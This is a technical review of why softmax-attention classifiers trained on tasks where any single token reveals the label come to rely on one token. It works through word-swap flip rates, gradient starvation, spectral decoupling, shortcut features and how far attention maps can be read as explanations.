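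Vocabulary size also changes the expected flip rate, because the task draws words with replacement. The top word occurs more than once in 43% of inputs with ten words per label, 23% with 20 and 12% with 40. In those inputs, the swap removes only one copy, and any remaining copy still supports the original label. The same top-word rule therefore gives flip rates of about 65%, 70% and 73%, respectively, so a modest rise from the smallest to the largest vocabulary would not show that models with larger vocabularies rely more on one word.

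### Several heads and layers

In a model with several heads, each head has its own ranking of words, and the model adds up the heads' outputs. A foreign word chosen because it ranks first in one head may rank anywhere in the others. If four equally strong heads each rely only on their top-ranked word, and the foreign word ranks first in just one, it determines a quarter of the output, while the rest comes from words that indicate the original label.

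Suppose further that the heads' rankings are independent and that a coin flip settles ties. The foreign word wins 76% of the time in the head that selected it, but only 10% of the time in each of the other heads, where it must outrank nine random words. The flip rate then falls from 76% with one head to 43% with two and 12% with four. If all the heads had the same ranking, it would stay at 76%. The decline that Varre and colleagues observed therefore fits their explanation that the heads concentrate on different words.

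The effect of a second layer is harder to interpret. After the first layer, the vector at each position also contains information from other words, so a word's score in the second layer depends on the rest of the input. A position with high attention in the second layer may carry evidence from other positions. A low flip rate could then mean that no single word has much influence, or that attention no longer identifies the most influential word.

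An exhaustive search could distinguish between these explanations. Any of the ten words in one input can replace any of the ten in the other, so there are only 100 possible replacements in each direction, and testing them all takes little compute for models this small. If none of them flips the prediction, the model is resistant to single-word changes.

Reporting the maximum rate over heads can't inflate the main result, because the model with one layer and one head has only one rate. With more heads, taking the maximum can only raise the reported rate, yet the rates fell. Chance alone probably inflates the maximum only slightly if the number of trials is large. With 1,000 independent swaps per head and a true rate of 10% in each of eight heads, the highest measured rate would be about 11.4% on average. The rate for each head would still be useful, since the maximum doesn't show whether one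 head or all of them are vulnerable.

### A random word for comparison

The published procedure exchanges only the most-attended words, never random ones. A model whose predictions were unstable on any mixed string would therefore also get a high flip rate, even if its attention were uniform.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested older text classifiers, which used recurrent networks with attention over the sentences of a document. They removed the sentence with the highest attention weight, rescaled the other weights and checked whether the predicted label changed. For comparison, they did the same with a randomly chosen sentence. Across four datasets, the label changed in about 8 to 12% of documents when the top sentence was removed but not when the random one was. The reverse happened in about 1 to 3%. Neither removal changed the label in 84 to 90% of documents,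 which Serrano and Smith partly attribute to several sentences each being enough to identify the topic.

For the swap test, one could choose both the inserted word and the replaced word either by attention or at random. A classifier that always follows its top word would produce the following flip rates, assuming random scores and no repeated words:

| Inserted word | Replaced word | Expected flip rate |
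|---|---|---|
| random | random | 10% |
| random | most attended | 18% |
| most attended | random | 53% |
| most attended | most attended | 76% |

The rate would be zero in every row for a classifier that weighs all words equally, and similar across all four rows for one that is simply unstable on mixed strings. The table also shows that inserting a high-scoring word has a larger effect than removing one.

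Serrano and Smith also removed items in order of attention until the predicted label changed, and compared how many removals this took with the number needed under other orderings, including a random one. Similarly, swapping more and more words until the prediction flips would give the swap test a finer scale. A model that weights ten words equally would need at least five swaps, and usually six. A four-head model in which each head follows a different word might need only two or three, even if swapping a single word almost never flips its prediction.

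### Separating the effect of training from the architecture

Softmax attention can be sensitive to a single word even before training. Bombari and Mondelli (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Word Sensitivity of Attention Layers*, analysed layers with random weights and measured the largest relative change in a layer's output when one word's vector changes by a limited amount. In a fully connected layer, this change shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of words $n$ grows. In a softmax attention layer, it does not shrink if $n$ grows more slowly than the dimension of the word vectors, because a suitably altered word can attract nearly all the attention of a fixed fraction of the other words.

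This result concerns the worst possible change, which may not correspond to any real word, while the swap test uses words from ordinary inputs. The result is still a good reason to include an untrained baseline. Since an untrained classifier cannot predict labels, the best baseline would keep the attention scores at their initial values and train everything else. If its flip rate were near zero and the fully trained model's were high, the difference would come from training the scores. Measuring the flip rate after each pass through the data would also show whether it keeps rising after accuracy reaches 100%.

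Longer inputs would help reveal how large the score gaps are. A foreign word that scores 3 above every other word has 69% of the weight among ten words, but only 17% among a hundred. To outweigh 99 equal words, it needs a lead of ln 99, or about 4.6. Length would hardly affect a classifier that strictly follows its top word, whose expected flip rate is 76% with ten words and 75% with a hundred if the vocabulary is large enough that words rarely repeat.

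In *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026) varied the relative speed of learning on a similar task with four classes, ten words specific to each class, and ten common words that carry no information about the class. They trained one-layer models until the loss was close to zero and measured the total attention to the class-specific words. When the model represented both the attention scores and the output as products of two matrices, as standard transformers do, it made many correct predictions with little attention to those words. Merging the two output matrices into one increased that attention. Raising the learning rate of the queries and keys also increased it in every version of the model.

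These results agree with the calculation for two tokens, in which faster learning of the values left the weights more even. They do not show that one word dominates, because a model could spread its attention evenly over all the class-specific words and get the same total. But they are a reason to repeat the swap test with different ratios between the learning rate of the values and that of the queries and keys. Varre and colleagues list only one learning rate for each model. If score learning drives the imbalance, the flip rate should rise as the queries and keys learn faster, even when the training loss is the same.

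### Mixed inputs in training

All the swapped strings lie outside the training data, and nothing in that data penalises reliance on one word. To test how much this matters, one could add mixed sequences to the training set and label each by the group with the most words. A classifier that follows its top word would then make errors during training. If its predictions still flipped after one swap, its reliance on a single word would be strong enough to persist despite contrary examples. If the flips disappeared, the uneven reliance would depend on training data in which any word reveals the label.

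The forum post *what transformers learn when they solve majority* describes one-layer, one-head transformers that learn to identify the more common of two symbols in a string of 11. The most successful models, which were trained with the Adam optimiser and represented each token by a single number, still had perfect accuracy on strings of length 301. Their attention was moderately uneven, with each token giving matching tokens about three times as much weight as non-matching ones. This is weak evidence about how far one token can dominate a prediction, because the vocabulary has only two symbols and identical symbols always get equal weight. The models also average over all positions instead of using a CLS token.

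The post also describes a pitfall for this control. Strings of even length can be ties, with equal numbers of both symbols and no majority. When about 22% of the training strings were ties with an arbitrary label, mean accuracy was 71%, compared with 96% after removing them. Sequences of ten words can also split five to five, so an experiment with mixed inputs would have to exclude ties or use an odd number of words.

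## Which of several equally informative tokens comes to dominate?

In the value-softmax model, the token with the largest initial value projection eventually gets nearly all the attention weight. These initial values are set randomly, so if all tokens are equally informative and equally common, which one dominates should be random. In ordinary text, some tokens are far more common than others and so get more updates during training. A large difference in frequency probably outweighs the random differences in initial values, but a difference of a few percent may not.

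### A random head start

If chance decides, classifiers trained from different random seeds should rely on different words. Varre and colleagues trained every configuration with five seeds, but they report flip rates and not which words scored highest, so their results don't test this prediction. The test would be easy to run. Five seeds give ten pairs of models, and comparing each pair's top words for four labels gives 40 comparisons. Two unrelated rankings of ten words agree on the top word 10% of the time, so about four comparisons should match by chance. Many more matches would mean that something other than the initialization favours certain words.

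The training data could cause such matches. The task draws its words at random, so their counts vary a little. With 40 words per label, the average word appears 625 times in the training set, but the most common word of a group appears about 680 times. If all five models train on the same sequences, the same word has this advantage in every model. A clean test would therefore give every word exactly the same count.

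Which token dominates matters for security. If it depends on the seed, a top word taken from one model has an arbitrary rank in another. By the idealised calculation for the swap test, that word would flip the second model's prediction in about 18% of trials instead of 76%. If it depends on frequency, an attacker could guess the dominant words from word counts, without access to the model.

A token's head start can also come from its attention score. For squared loss, Varre and colleagues analyse a model whose value vectors all start at zero and whose scores start unequal, and they find that the token with the highest initial score keeps its lead. In real networks both quantities start unequal, and they may favour different tokens. In the two-token equations from the value-softmax model, the sum of the value lead and the score lead grows exponentially in rescaled time while their difference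 decays, so the token with the larger combined lead wins. (The score lead here is the difference between the exponentiated scores, which is close to the plain difference when both scores are small.) A token that is 0.10 ahead in value and 0.06 behind in score will win, but it would lose if it were 0.15 behind in score. If the values learn four times as fast as the scores, a score lead counts twice as much as a value lead.

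### How frequency enters the first training step

Wu and colleagues study how word counts shape their one-layer classifier, in which a word's value is the dot product of its embedding with the fixed output vector v (of length 1) and its attention score is the dot product with the CLS embedding p. For a data set of n sequences with T tokens each and labels y = 1 or y = −1, they define the average signed frequency of a word s as

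$$\alpha_s = \frac{1}{nT}\sum_{(X,y)} y \cdot (\text{number of times } s \text{ occurs in } X)$$

Wu and colleagues take a word's empirical importance to be the number of times it occurs under the positive label minus the number under the negative label, divided by the total number of tokens. This measure combines how common the word is with how reliably it indicates one label. Dividing the same difference by the word's own count instead gives its label purity, which measures reliability alone and runs from −1 to 1.

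Suppose a data set has 100 tokens in total, and four of its words have these counts:

| Word | Positive | Negative | Signed frequency | Label purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tisk | 9 | 0 | 0.09 | 1 |
| okkin | 3 | 0 | 0.03 | 1 |
| vum | 12 | 6 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| the | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Both "tisk" and "okkin" identify the label with certainty, but "tisk" has three times the signed frequency. Even "vum", which points to the wrong label a third of the time, has twice the signed frequency of "okkin". In a single-token-sufficient task, every word has a purity of 1 or −1, so the signed frequencies of a label's words differ only if their frequencies do.

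Wu and colleagues prove that one step of gradient descent with step size $\eta_0$ moves each embedding by approximately $\frac{\eta_0}{2}\alpha_s v$. At the start, the attention weights are almost uniform and the model gives each label a probability of about one half, so every occurrence of a word shifts its embedding by about the same amount, towards $v$ in a positive sequence and away from it in a negative one. These shifts add up in proportion to the word's signed frequency, $\alpha_s$. The CLS embedding hardly moves, so the first step changes the words' values but barely changes their attention scores.

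The proof needs very large embeddings because its error bound is $11\,\eta_0 d^{-1/4}$, where d is the embedding dimension. For d = 2,048, the size Wu and colleagues use in their experiments, the bound is about 1.6 $\eta_0$, more than three times the largest shift any word could receive. The theorem by itself therefore guarantees little for networks of realistic size, though the argument about adding up pushes doesn't depend on this bound.

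### Frequency against the head start

A rough calculation shows when word frequency should outweigh random differences at initialization. With the random initialization of Wu and colleagues and d = 2,048, the initial values of two words typically differ by about 0.03. If attention stays uniform early in training, the values of words that all point to the same label grow in proportion to the words' frequencies under plain gradient descent.

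If one word is twice as common as another, the gap due to frequency reaches 0.03 when the average value is about 0.05. The loss has then barely fallen, from 0.69 to 0.67, so frequency takes over almost immediately. If the counts differ by 3%, the effects of frequency and the initial gap become equal only when the average value is about 1 and the loss has fallen to 0.31. By then the feedback between values and scores has begun to widen the initial gap, and either word could come to dominate.

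A common word that dominates also determines more predictions because it appears in more inputs. When ten words are equally likely, each appears in 65% of the ten-word inputs with its label. A word that makes up 20% of the tokens appears in 89%. The model also reduces the loss early by learning the common words, which leaves less error for learning the rarer ones, an effect known as gradient starvation.

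### Which words the trained attention selects

After the first training step, Wu and colleagues freeze the word embeddings and train only the CLS embedding p, using gradient flow. Their theorem assumes that each sequence has one informative word. Under this assumption, p grows without limit, so the softmax becomes ever sharper. If the direction of p converges, the informative word has the highest score in every sequence, although an irrelevant word may tie with it.

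The limiting direction also has the largest score margin among directions that select the same words. This margin is the smallest gap, over all training sequences, between the scores of a selected word and an unselected one when p has length 1. A support vector machine similarly separates two classes by the widest possible gap, but between labelled examples instead of words.

The theorem doesn't predict which of several sufficient words comes to dominate, because it allows only one per sequence. Its conditions are also extreme. For 100 sequences of ten words, the first step size must be at least four million and the embedding dimension must exceed $10^{120}$.

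But the gradient formula used in the proof holds for any data set, so it also applies to sufficient words. For each pair of words in a sequence, it favours a higher score for the word whose value supports the correct label more strongly. After the first step, this will tend to be the more frequent of two equally informative words, so that word's score then tends to rise above the other's.

### The experiments on synthetic data and reviews

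Wu and colleagues tested their account on synthetic sequences of 256 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. On average, about 13 tokens in each sequence carried information about the label. These tokens had eight levels of reliability, indicating the right label between 55% and 98% of the time. After training, more reliable tokens had higher attention scores, and the scores of irrelevant tokens clustered around zero. The informative tokens were all equally common, so this experiment shows an effect of reliability, not frequency.

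They also trained classifiers on two collections of reviews, IMDB and Yelp. IMDB has 50,000 film reviews averaging 239 words. From the larger Yelp collection they sampled reviews of 1,000 to 1,500 characters, labelled those with one or two stars negative and those with four or five positive, and dropped those with three. They removed very common function words, reduced the remaining words to their stems and discarded tokens that occurred fewer than 50 times. In these runs they trained all parameters, including the output vector, for 500 passes through the data.

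In both collections, words more typical of positive reviews had higher values, and words strongly associated with either label had higher attention scores than neutral ones. The same pattern appeared in a two-layer model with a skip connection and LayerNorm, which fitted the training data far better, with a final loss on the order of 0.00001 compared with 0.1 for the one-layer model.

These results are weaker evidence about frequency than they may seem. Wu and colleagues say they show that more frequent tokens get higher attention scores, but their plots have label purity on the horizontal axis, so a word that occurs 60 times can appear beside one that occurs 6,000 times. They report no correlations, and they trained with AdamW, which rescales updates in a way that reduces the advantage of common words. Plotting attention score against count for words of nearly equal purity would separate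 the effect of frequency from that of purity.

### Frequency in next-token prediction

An earlier analysis, *Scan and Snap*, does consider frequency among tokens that are each sufficient. Its one-layer transformer predicts the next token of a long sequence, using the last token as the query to attend to the tokens before it. A token is "distinct" if it occurs with only one possible next token and "common" if it occurs with several. A distinct token therefore reveals the answer by itself, like a word in a single-token-sufficient task.

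Training first reduces the attention to common tokens. Among distinct tokens, it then reduces the weight of those that rarely occur with the query token, starting with the rarest. This process slows sharply before one token receives all the attention. The weights then change only logarithmically with time, so the mixture of tokens stays nearly fixed. The paper confirms this pattern on synthetic data and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

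Part of this frequency bias comes from the number of copies of each token. In a long sequence, the total attention to a token is proportional to $P e^{z}$, where $P$ is the token's share of the sequence and $z$ is its score. At equal scores, a token with twice the share therefore gets twice the total attention. This effect wouldn't help an attacker who inserts a single copy, who would benefit only from a higher score, which training also gives frequent tokens.

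The proof assumes that the output layer learns much faster than attention and that every score starts at zero. Two distinct tokens with identical frequencies would therefore stay tied, since neither has a head start. The available results cover different combinations of informativeness and frequency:

| Result | Is each token sufficient? | Are they equally common? | Which token gains attention |
|---|---|---|---|
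| Varre and colleagues, theorem | yes | yes (one input) | the one with the largest initial value |
| *Scan and Snap*, distinct tokens | yes | no | the most frequent |
| Wu and colleagues, theorem | only one per sequence | not relevant | the informative one |
| Wu and colleagues, synthetic data | no | yes | the most reliable |
| Wu and colleagues, reviews | no | no | the most reliable; frequency not separated |

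Only Varre and colleagues' theorem covers tokens that are both sufficient and equally common, and it applies to a single input with freely adjustable scores.

### Tasks that require selection or balance

When few tokens carry information, the content of the tokens determines which one dominates. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* considers sequences of L random vectors. Positive examples have a fixed signal vector added to a few tokens at varying positions, and negative examples contain only noise. A classifier that averages all tokens dilutes the signal, so the signal's strength must grow faster than $\sqrt{L}$ for the error to vanish. With attention, a strength slightly above $\sqrt{2 \log L}$ is enough. For 10,000 tokens, $\sqrt{L}$ is 100 and $\sqrt{2 \log L}$ is about 4.3.

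The advantage depends on the competition between tokens. Replacing the softmax with a function that acts on each score separately, such as the sigmoid, makes the required strength grow like $\sqrt{L}$ again. Competition thus lets a classifier find rare evidence here, but makes it neglect good evidence in tasks where any single token is sufficient.

Softmax attention can stay evenly spread across tokens when a task needs several of them at once. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) trained a one-layer, one-head transformer on transitive inference, which means concluding from "A implies B" and "B implies C" that A implies C. The symbols form several separate chains, and the model must decide whether the second of two given symbols follows from the first. In their experiments, the negative examples pair symbols from different chains, so neither symbol alone reveals the answer.

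Across 1,000 examples, the trained attention weights were close to uniform. Tong and colleagues conjecture that this is due to the symmetry of the task. Every symbol appears equally often in positive and negative examples, so giving one symbol more weight would help with some pairs and hurt with others. They do not prove this, but the measurement shows that softmax attention trained with cross-entropy does not always concentrate on one token.

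A theoretical result for another task supports this. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) shows that training moves attention onto two target tokens and keeps their weights balanced, because a large imbalance would cause wrong predictions and increase the loss. When any single token reveals the label, the loss does not enforce this balance.

### The output layer learns first

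The output layer often starts to distinguish between tokens before attention does, so early differences in value strongly influence which token comes to dominate. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) studies a one-layer classifier that must detect whether a string contains a particular symbol. When the output layer and attention were trained together with an alphabet of 50 symbols, the target symbol's output weight pulled ahead first. Attention began to move noticeably at step 31 and was almost fully on the target by step 127.

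This order matters for learning. They prove that taking one gradient step on uniform attention and then training only the output layer fails for at least one choice of target symbol. In their experiments, this schedule averaged 76% test accuracy. Taking one step on the output layer, then one on attention, and then training the output layer further reached 100%.

Attention changes later because, as in the value-softmax model, the scores don't move until the tokens' values differ. The sparse-token analysis shows the same order. From a zero initialization, the first gradient step partly aligns the output weights with the signal, and only the second step changes the query. The second step can turn attention away from the informative tokens, depending on the learning rates and the share of positive examples.

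Random differences in the output layer can also guide attention from the start. Han and Ghoshdastidar found that training attention alone reached 94% accuracy on a task where a string had to contain two target symbols, compared with 93% for their three-step schedule. The model had four heads, and they suggest that the random output weights of some heads already favoured a target symbol. The value-softmax theorem assumes this kind of initial preference.

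In another of their tasks, the tokens are nearly interchangeable. A string is positive if it contains at least one of two target symbols, so either symbol is sufficient when both appear. The two are equally common, so neither has an advantage from frequency. Joint training reached 100% accuracy over 50 seeds, which is compatible with any division of attention between them. Comparing the two attention scores across seeds would show whether one symbol tends to dominate and whether the dominant symbol changes from seed to seed. However, training used squared loss, so the value-softmax theory predicts a weaker imbalance than cross-entropy would produce.

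## Would a classifier without attention also neglect sufficient cues?

Networks without attention can also neglect a cue that is sufficient by itself. In most published examples, though, the favoured cue is more common or easier to learn than the neglected one. In a single-token-sufficient task, the words are equally common and equally easy to learn, and whether a network without attention favours one word depends on how it combines the words.

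### Adding up one weight per token

The simplest text classifier without attention gives each token one trained number, $u_i$, and adds up the numbers of all the tokens in the input. With two labels, this sum is the margin m. Under logistic loss, every token in the input has the same gradient:

$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = \gamma, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

If two tokens always occur together, their weights increase by the same amount, so any initial gap between them stays constant. If the weights start at 0.05 and −0.05, they reach 5.32 and 5.22 by the time the loss has fallen to 0.00003, and each token supplies about half of the margin. With softmax attention and the same starting values, the first token supplies more than 99% of it.

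Varre and colleagues compare softmax attention with a linear network, which multiplies each value vector by its raw score. In the linear network, a larger score still makes a token's value grow faster, and a larger value makes its score grow faster, so the gap between tokens widens. But increasing one token's weight doesn't reduce another's, and the ratio between their contributions levels off. Training therefore doesn't generally single out one token.

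The table compares four ways of combining two tokens that always occur together. The values start at 0.05 and −0.05, any weights start at one half, and training stops at the same loss in all four cases. The numbers are calculations, not results from the paper.

| Combination rule | Margin from token 1 | Margin from token 2 | Margin if token 2 occurs alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of weights | 5.32 | 5.22 | 5.22 |
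| Score times value, no softmax | 6.31 | 4.23 | 4.23 |
| Softmax attention | 10.49 | 0.06 | 3.25 |
| Largest value only | 10.54 | 0 | −0.05 |

The last row shows that removing attention does not guarantee balanced reliance on the tokens. If the classifier uses only the largest value, only the leading token gets a gradient, so the classifier never learns to use the other. Depth can also amplify one token's lead over another. Suppose each token's weight is a product of trained factors, and a token's factors start out positive and equal to each other. With two factors per token, the ratio between two tokens' weights stays constant, but with three, the leader's share of the total tends to 1.

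In the actual task, words do not always occur together. Ten random draws from a group of ten words miss any given word 35% of the time. In an additive classifier, this variation shrinks the gaps between word weights. Inputs with many copies of a high-weight word have a large margin and little remaining error, so its weight grows more slowly than that of a low-weight word, whose inputs leave more error. Under softmax attention, a word's lead instead speeds up further learning.

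An additive classifier's prediction is also harder to flip, because a foreign word needs a larger weight than the nine original words combined. With softmax attention, the foreign word only needs a score 2.2 higher than theirs.

### A common cue and a rarer one

Differences in frequency create an imbalance even in an additive classifier. Let token A occur in every example of a label and token B in only half of them. Their weights then follow

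$$\frac{du_A}{dt} = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{u_A+u_B}} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{u_A}}, \qquad \frac{du_B}{dt} = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{u_A+u_B}}$$

B's weight changes only on examples that also contain A, and A has already reduced the error on them. If both weights start at zero, A's weight initially grows twice as fast as B's. By the time A alone gives the right label a probability of 99.99%, its weight is growing about nine times as fast as B's, and B alone gives the right label a probability of only 89%. Without A, B would have reached about 99.99% in the same training time.

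Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation. They analysed a network with one hidden layer in which one feature appears in every example of a class and another in a fraction λ of them. Neither appears in the other class, so both are sufficient. Training stops once the network gives every example of the class a probability of at least 1 − δ. Their theorem then limits the probability for an input that contains only the rarer feature:

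$$P \le \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\right)^{\lambda}}$$

If training stops at 99.99%, the limit is 99% for a feature in half of the examples, 72% for one in a tenth and 52% for one in a hundred. For λ = 0.5, the additive calculation above gives 89% instead of 99%, so starvation can be considerably worse than the limit suggests. With λ = 1 the limit is 1 − δ, so the theorem does not imply an imbalance between equally common features.

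Tachet des Combes and colleagues also tested the effect on photographs of cats and dogs. They made the dog pictures brighter and the cat pictures darker, then trained a standard deep network on the modified pictures. It classified all the modified test images correctly but only 43.2% of the untouched ones, slightly worse than guessing. The modified pictures still contained whiskers, ears and everything else that distinguishes the animals. The researchers attribute the failure to frequency, since brightness is present in every picture and any particular detail appears in far fewer. But brightness is also much easier to detect than the shape of an animal, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

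### Strong cues and weak cues

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, extended the idea from frequency to strength. They approximate a very wide network as a linear function of its parameters, and split its gradients on the training examples into perpendicular directions, which they call features. Feature j has a strength $s_j$, and the trained network has a response $z_j^*$ to it. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger reduces the response to feature 2:

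$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0$$

Their main theorem proves this inequality for two features when feature 1 is stronger and the two overlap slightly in the training examples. It assumes two labels and cross-entropy with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. For features of equal strength, their equations have an exact solution in which no feature gains an advantage from its strength.

A small change in the data can make a network drop a cue, as a two-dimensional example shows. A network with 500 hidden units has to separate two classes of points in a plane. In one version, no straight line separates the classes, and the network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. In the other, a slight shift of the points opens a gap of 0.1 between the classes along the horizontal axis. The network then uses only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passes very close to the points.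 Longer training, weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation and the Adam optimiser all failed to restore the curved boundary.

### Spectral decoupling

As a remedy, Pezeshki and colleagues propose spectral decoupling, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the network's outputs. If $m_i$ is the margin on training example i, the loss becomes

$$\sum_i \log(1+e^{-m_i}) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i m_i^2$$

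Under weight decay, an example's remaining error depends on the other examples that share its features. In the linear approximation, the new penalty removes this dependence, and every example ends with the same finite margin. With a penalty strength of λ = 0.1, that margin is 1.63, which corresponds to a probability of 84%. A network that relies on one strong cue tends to give larger margins to the examples that contain more of it, so it must also use the weaker cues to equalize the margins.

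| Test | Ordinary cross-entropy | Spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 92.8% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10, altered to mislead the network | 30.1% | 67.7% |
| Coloured digits, colour cue reversed | 23.7% | 68.4% |
| CelebA hair colour, average | 94.6% | 91.6% |
| CelebA hair colour, worst group | 40.4% | 83.2% |

In the coloured-digit task, the network classifies digits as 0–4 or 5–9. Colour matches the label in 80 or 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so no method can be expected to exceed 75% accuracy. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the worst group is blond men, who make up less than 1% of the training set.

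Two of these gains depended on extra tuning. Pezeshki and colleagues chose the settings for the coloured digits with access to the test data, as they did for the competing methods. For CelebA, they used a variant of the penalty with four separately tuned settings.

The networks trained with and without the spectral decoupling penalty both learned to use colour, since both had an accuracy of 9.4% when the digits were removed and only the reversed colour cue was left. But the network trained with the penalty was less confident in these predictions. It had also learned the shapes of the digits, so shape could outweigh colour when both were present.

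In an additive classifier, spectral decoupling would not balance two tokens that always occur together, because their gradients remain identical. With softmax attention, it should help by limiting the margin. In the two-token example with λ = 0.1, training would follow the same path as before but stop at a margin of 1.63. At that point the attention weights would be about 0.56 and 0.44, instead of continuing towards 1 and 0.

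### Images with two sufficient cues

In the image experiment closest to a task where any single token reveals the label, each picture contains two cues, either of which predicts the label perfectly. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated pictures of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours. In one version, shape and colour always matched (every triangle might be red, for example), so either one revealed the label. In another, shape and texture matched. In both versions, the third feature varied independently of the label.

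One study trained two convolutional networks without attention, AlexNet and ResNet-50, and froze them. It then trained a linear classifier to read each feature from the activations of the upper layers. This measures how well a layer represents a feature, not how much the network's prediction depends on it.

One feature was always much easier to read from the trained network than the other. Colour was easier to read than shape, and shape was easier than texture. The ranking was the same in an untrained network. In some layers of AlexNet, training made the less readable feature harder to read than it was in an untrained network, even though that feature predicted the label perfectly. Gradient starvation explains slow learning, but it doesn't obviously explain this loss of information. Hermann and Lampinen found the same kind of suppression for features that were irrelevant to the task, so training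 may suppress redundant features in much the same way as irrelevant ones.

A network can even rely more on an easy cue than on a more reliable one. In another experiment, they gave a five-layer network strings of 32 bits. Half of the bits contained an easy cue that a single linear layer can detect. The other half contained a hard cue that depends on a combination of bits and matched the label 90% of the time. To measure reliance on the cues, they tested the network on data in which one of the two was random. The network relied more on the easy cue even when that cue matched the label only 80% of the time.

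Colour, shape and texture differ in how easily a network can extract them, so it is predictable which one the network will rely on. Two invented words that appear equally often don't differ in this way. The experiment therefore shows that networks without attention can neglect a sufficient cue, but not that they would rely more on one of two interchangeable cues.

### Learning speed and the tangent kernel

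Later work has tried to predict which cue a network will rely on. The neural tangent kernel measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output on another. Its eigenfunctions are patterns of output that training corrects independently, each at a speed set by its eigenvalue. With squared loss, the error in each pattern shrinks exponentially, so if one eigenvalue is twice another, the error in the slower pattern is still at 10% of its initial value when the error in the faster one has fallen to 1%.

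In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) apply this to data that fall into clusters, such as waterbirds photographed over water and waterbirds photographed over land. They prove that, in a linear network, directions associated with larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them faster. If the background matches the bird in 95% of the pictures, the larger clusters are those with matching backgrounds.

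Lim and colleagues show that the cue learned more slowly may never catch up if the examples within each cluster vary. Suppose four clusters have perpendicular centres at distance 1 from the origin, two containing 45% of the data each and two containing 5% each. By the paper's formula, the trained network gives the direction of a large cluster 6.5 times as much weight as that of a small one if the variance within clusters is 1, but only 1.2 times as much if the variance is 0.01.

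Spectral decoupling may not remove the underlying cause. As the penalty grows without limit, the balance between features in a linear network approaches the balance under squared loss, which also favours the large clusters. The drive towards ever larger margins is therefore not the only source of the bias. This doesn't contradict the improvements in the table above, which used moderate penalties on nonlinear networks.

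The kernel calculation gives a different result for interchangeable words. For an additive classifier with ten words per label and ten draws per input, the pattern that treats a label's words alike has an eigenvalue ten times as large as any pattern that contrasts them. The label depends only on the first pattern, so the classifier learns those words together. Lim and colleagues' analysis does not cover softmax attention with trainable scores and values, where the kernel changes as the weights concentrate.

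### Training examples as players in a game

In the comparison between softmax attention and natural selection, the tokens in the value-softmax model compete for attention weight. Li and colleagues also use evolutionary game theory, but their players are training examples. Each example can steer the network towards a core feature or a shortcut, and its payoff is the reduction in its own loss. A strategy with an above-average payoff spreads to more examples.

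The game has two stable outcomes, one for each strategy. Li and colleagues prove that, in the long run, training on the whole data set at once favours the shortcut, while training on small random batches favours the core feature. In a small batch, examples that follow the core feature can form a majority by chance and reinforce each other, even if they are a minority overall.

The proofs rest on the strong assumptions that the network already contains separate subnetworks for the two features and that the loss is squared error. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their random groups only approximate real mini-batches. On coloured digits with a colour cue that was right 90% of the time, the gradients of a network trained with the full data set as one batch still separated the images by colour. With batches of 128, the gradients separated the images by digit class. Ordinary test accuracy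 differed only slightly, at 97.1% against 98.1%.

The two strategies also differ from the start in the model. Steering towards the shortcut slightly strengthens the core subnetwork, while steering towards the core feature weakens the shortcut subnetwork. Two interchangeable words have no such asymmetry, so the theorems do not predict which one a classifier would rely on, or whether smaller batches would make it use both.

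### What softmax attention adds

Cues compete for a shared error signal in any architecture, because a cue that reduces the error leaves less for the others to learn from. Common or easy cues benefit because they reduce the error first. This explains the brightness experiment and probably much of the preference for colour over shape. But when two cues are equally common and easy, the smaller error slows learning of both by the same factor, so in an additive classifier it cannot turn a tiny random lead into a large one.

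Softmax attention amplifies one cue's lead over the others through feedback between attention weights and values. Networks that take a maximum or multiply several trained numbers can also amplify a lead, but gradient descent on redundant cues doesn't always have this effect.

A direct comparison would need a classifier without attention on the same task. Varre and colleagues ran their exchange test on six attention functions but not on such a classifier. The control with untrained attention scores, suggested earlier for that test, would come close, and giving every word the same fixed weight would remove attention altogether. If the account above is right, almost no single-word replacement should flip the prediction of a classifier without attention, and longer training should not change that.

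## What can an attention map tell us about such a classifier?

An attention map displays a model's attention weights, usually by shading each input token according to its weight. If a classifier has learned to concentrate its attention, one token in the map is much brighter than the rest. For a one-layer, one-head classifier trained on a single-token-sufficient task, a reader would be largely right to conclude that this token drives the model's output. The reader would be wrong to conclude that the token was more informative than the others, that the task required the model to select it, or that the model will handle new inputs well.

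### One layer and one head

In such a classifier, a token with nearly all the attention weight normally supplies nearly all the margin. Its share of the margin may be larger than its weight, because it also has the largest value projection. In the earlier two-token example, the leading token supplies 78% of the margin when its weight is 0.72, and 95% when its weight is 0.90. A token with nearly all the weight would not supply nearly all the margin if its value vector were very weak.

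A token can drive the output without being necessary for it. The table below shows the same example late in training, when the attention weights are 0.98 and 0.02 and the value projections are 10.67 and 3.25. The foreign token in the last two rows has the same score as the token it replaces, and it supports the other label as strongly as that token supported the original one.

| Change | Margin | Probability of the original label |
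|---|---|---|
| None | 10.54 | 99.997% |
| Give both tokens equal weight | 6.96 | 99.9% |
| Exchange the two weights | 3.38 | 96.7% |
| Delete the bright token | 3.25 | 96.3% |
| Replace the dim token with a foreign one | 10.43 | 99.997% |
| Replace the bright token with a foreign one | −10.43 | 0.003% |

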